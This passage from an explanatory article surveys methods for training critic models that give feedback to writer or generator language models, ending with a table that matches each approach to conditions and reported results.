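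For tasks without checkable answers, *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* describes a similar remedy. The critic first trains on critiques of the current writer's drafts. The writer then trains to prefer its improved revisions to the drafts they came from, and the cycle repeats. This teaches the writer to produce better first drafts, and each new round retrains the critic on the weaknesses the writer still has.

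The study also found that a critic's usefulness depends on the writer model that receives its critiques. Replacing a small critic with a larger one produced critiques that a judge rated more highly, but on average the same writer followed them only slightly better and its revisions improved only slightly more. A larger writer given the same critique followed it better and improved more. An 8-billion-parameter critic trained for its writer beat a 120-billion-parameter critic without that training. Training the critic and writer together raised Qwen3-8B's score on WritingBench, a test of writing tasks, from 72.3 to 76.7. Language models supplied the training rewards and graded the results, so part of the gain may reflect a better fit to what such models score highly.

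Joint training requires access to the generator's weights and more computation. Li and colleagues used 16 GPUs, and each task in their training involved nine attempts and eight critiques. Developers whose critic advises a closed model cannot train the two together. They can only retest the critic when the provider releases a new version of the model, and retrain the critic if it no longer helps.

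### Matching the approach to the conditions

| Conditions | Approach | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| The model can check its answers easily, and there is no budget for training | Prompt one model to revise | Claude Haiku 4.5 fixed most of its wrong answers to logic puzzles in Stav and colleagues' tests |
| Answers are short, and fresh attempts are often right | Vote over fresh attempts | Voting beat debate on grade-school maths in Huang and colleagues' tests |
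| A program can check each answer in use | Return its messages to the generator | Goedel-Prover-V2 needed far fewer attempts when it could revise its proofs using Lean's messages |
| The generator's weights are closed, and the task needs specialised knowledge | Train a small critic with a cheaper model | An advisor trained with GPT-4.1 mini also helped GPT-5.2 with tax returns in Asawa and colleagues' test |
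| A cheap agent wastes steps on long tasks | Add a small trained critic | Qwen3-Next-80B solved more tasks at less than half the cost, as Gandhi and colleagues report |
| The weights are open, and an answer key exists | Train the generator, then a critic for it | A new critic still helped Qwen3-4B after its own training had levelled off in Polezhaev and colleagues' experiments |
| The generator is still learning from critiques | Train the critic alongside it | Qwen3-4B did better on all four tasks than with a frozen critic in Li and colleagues' experiments |
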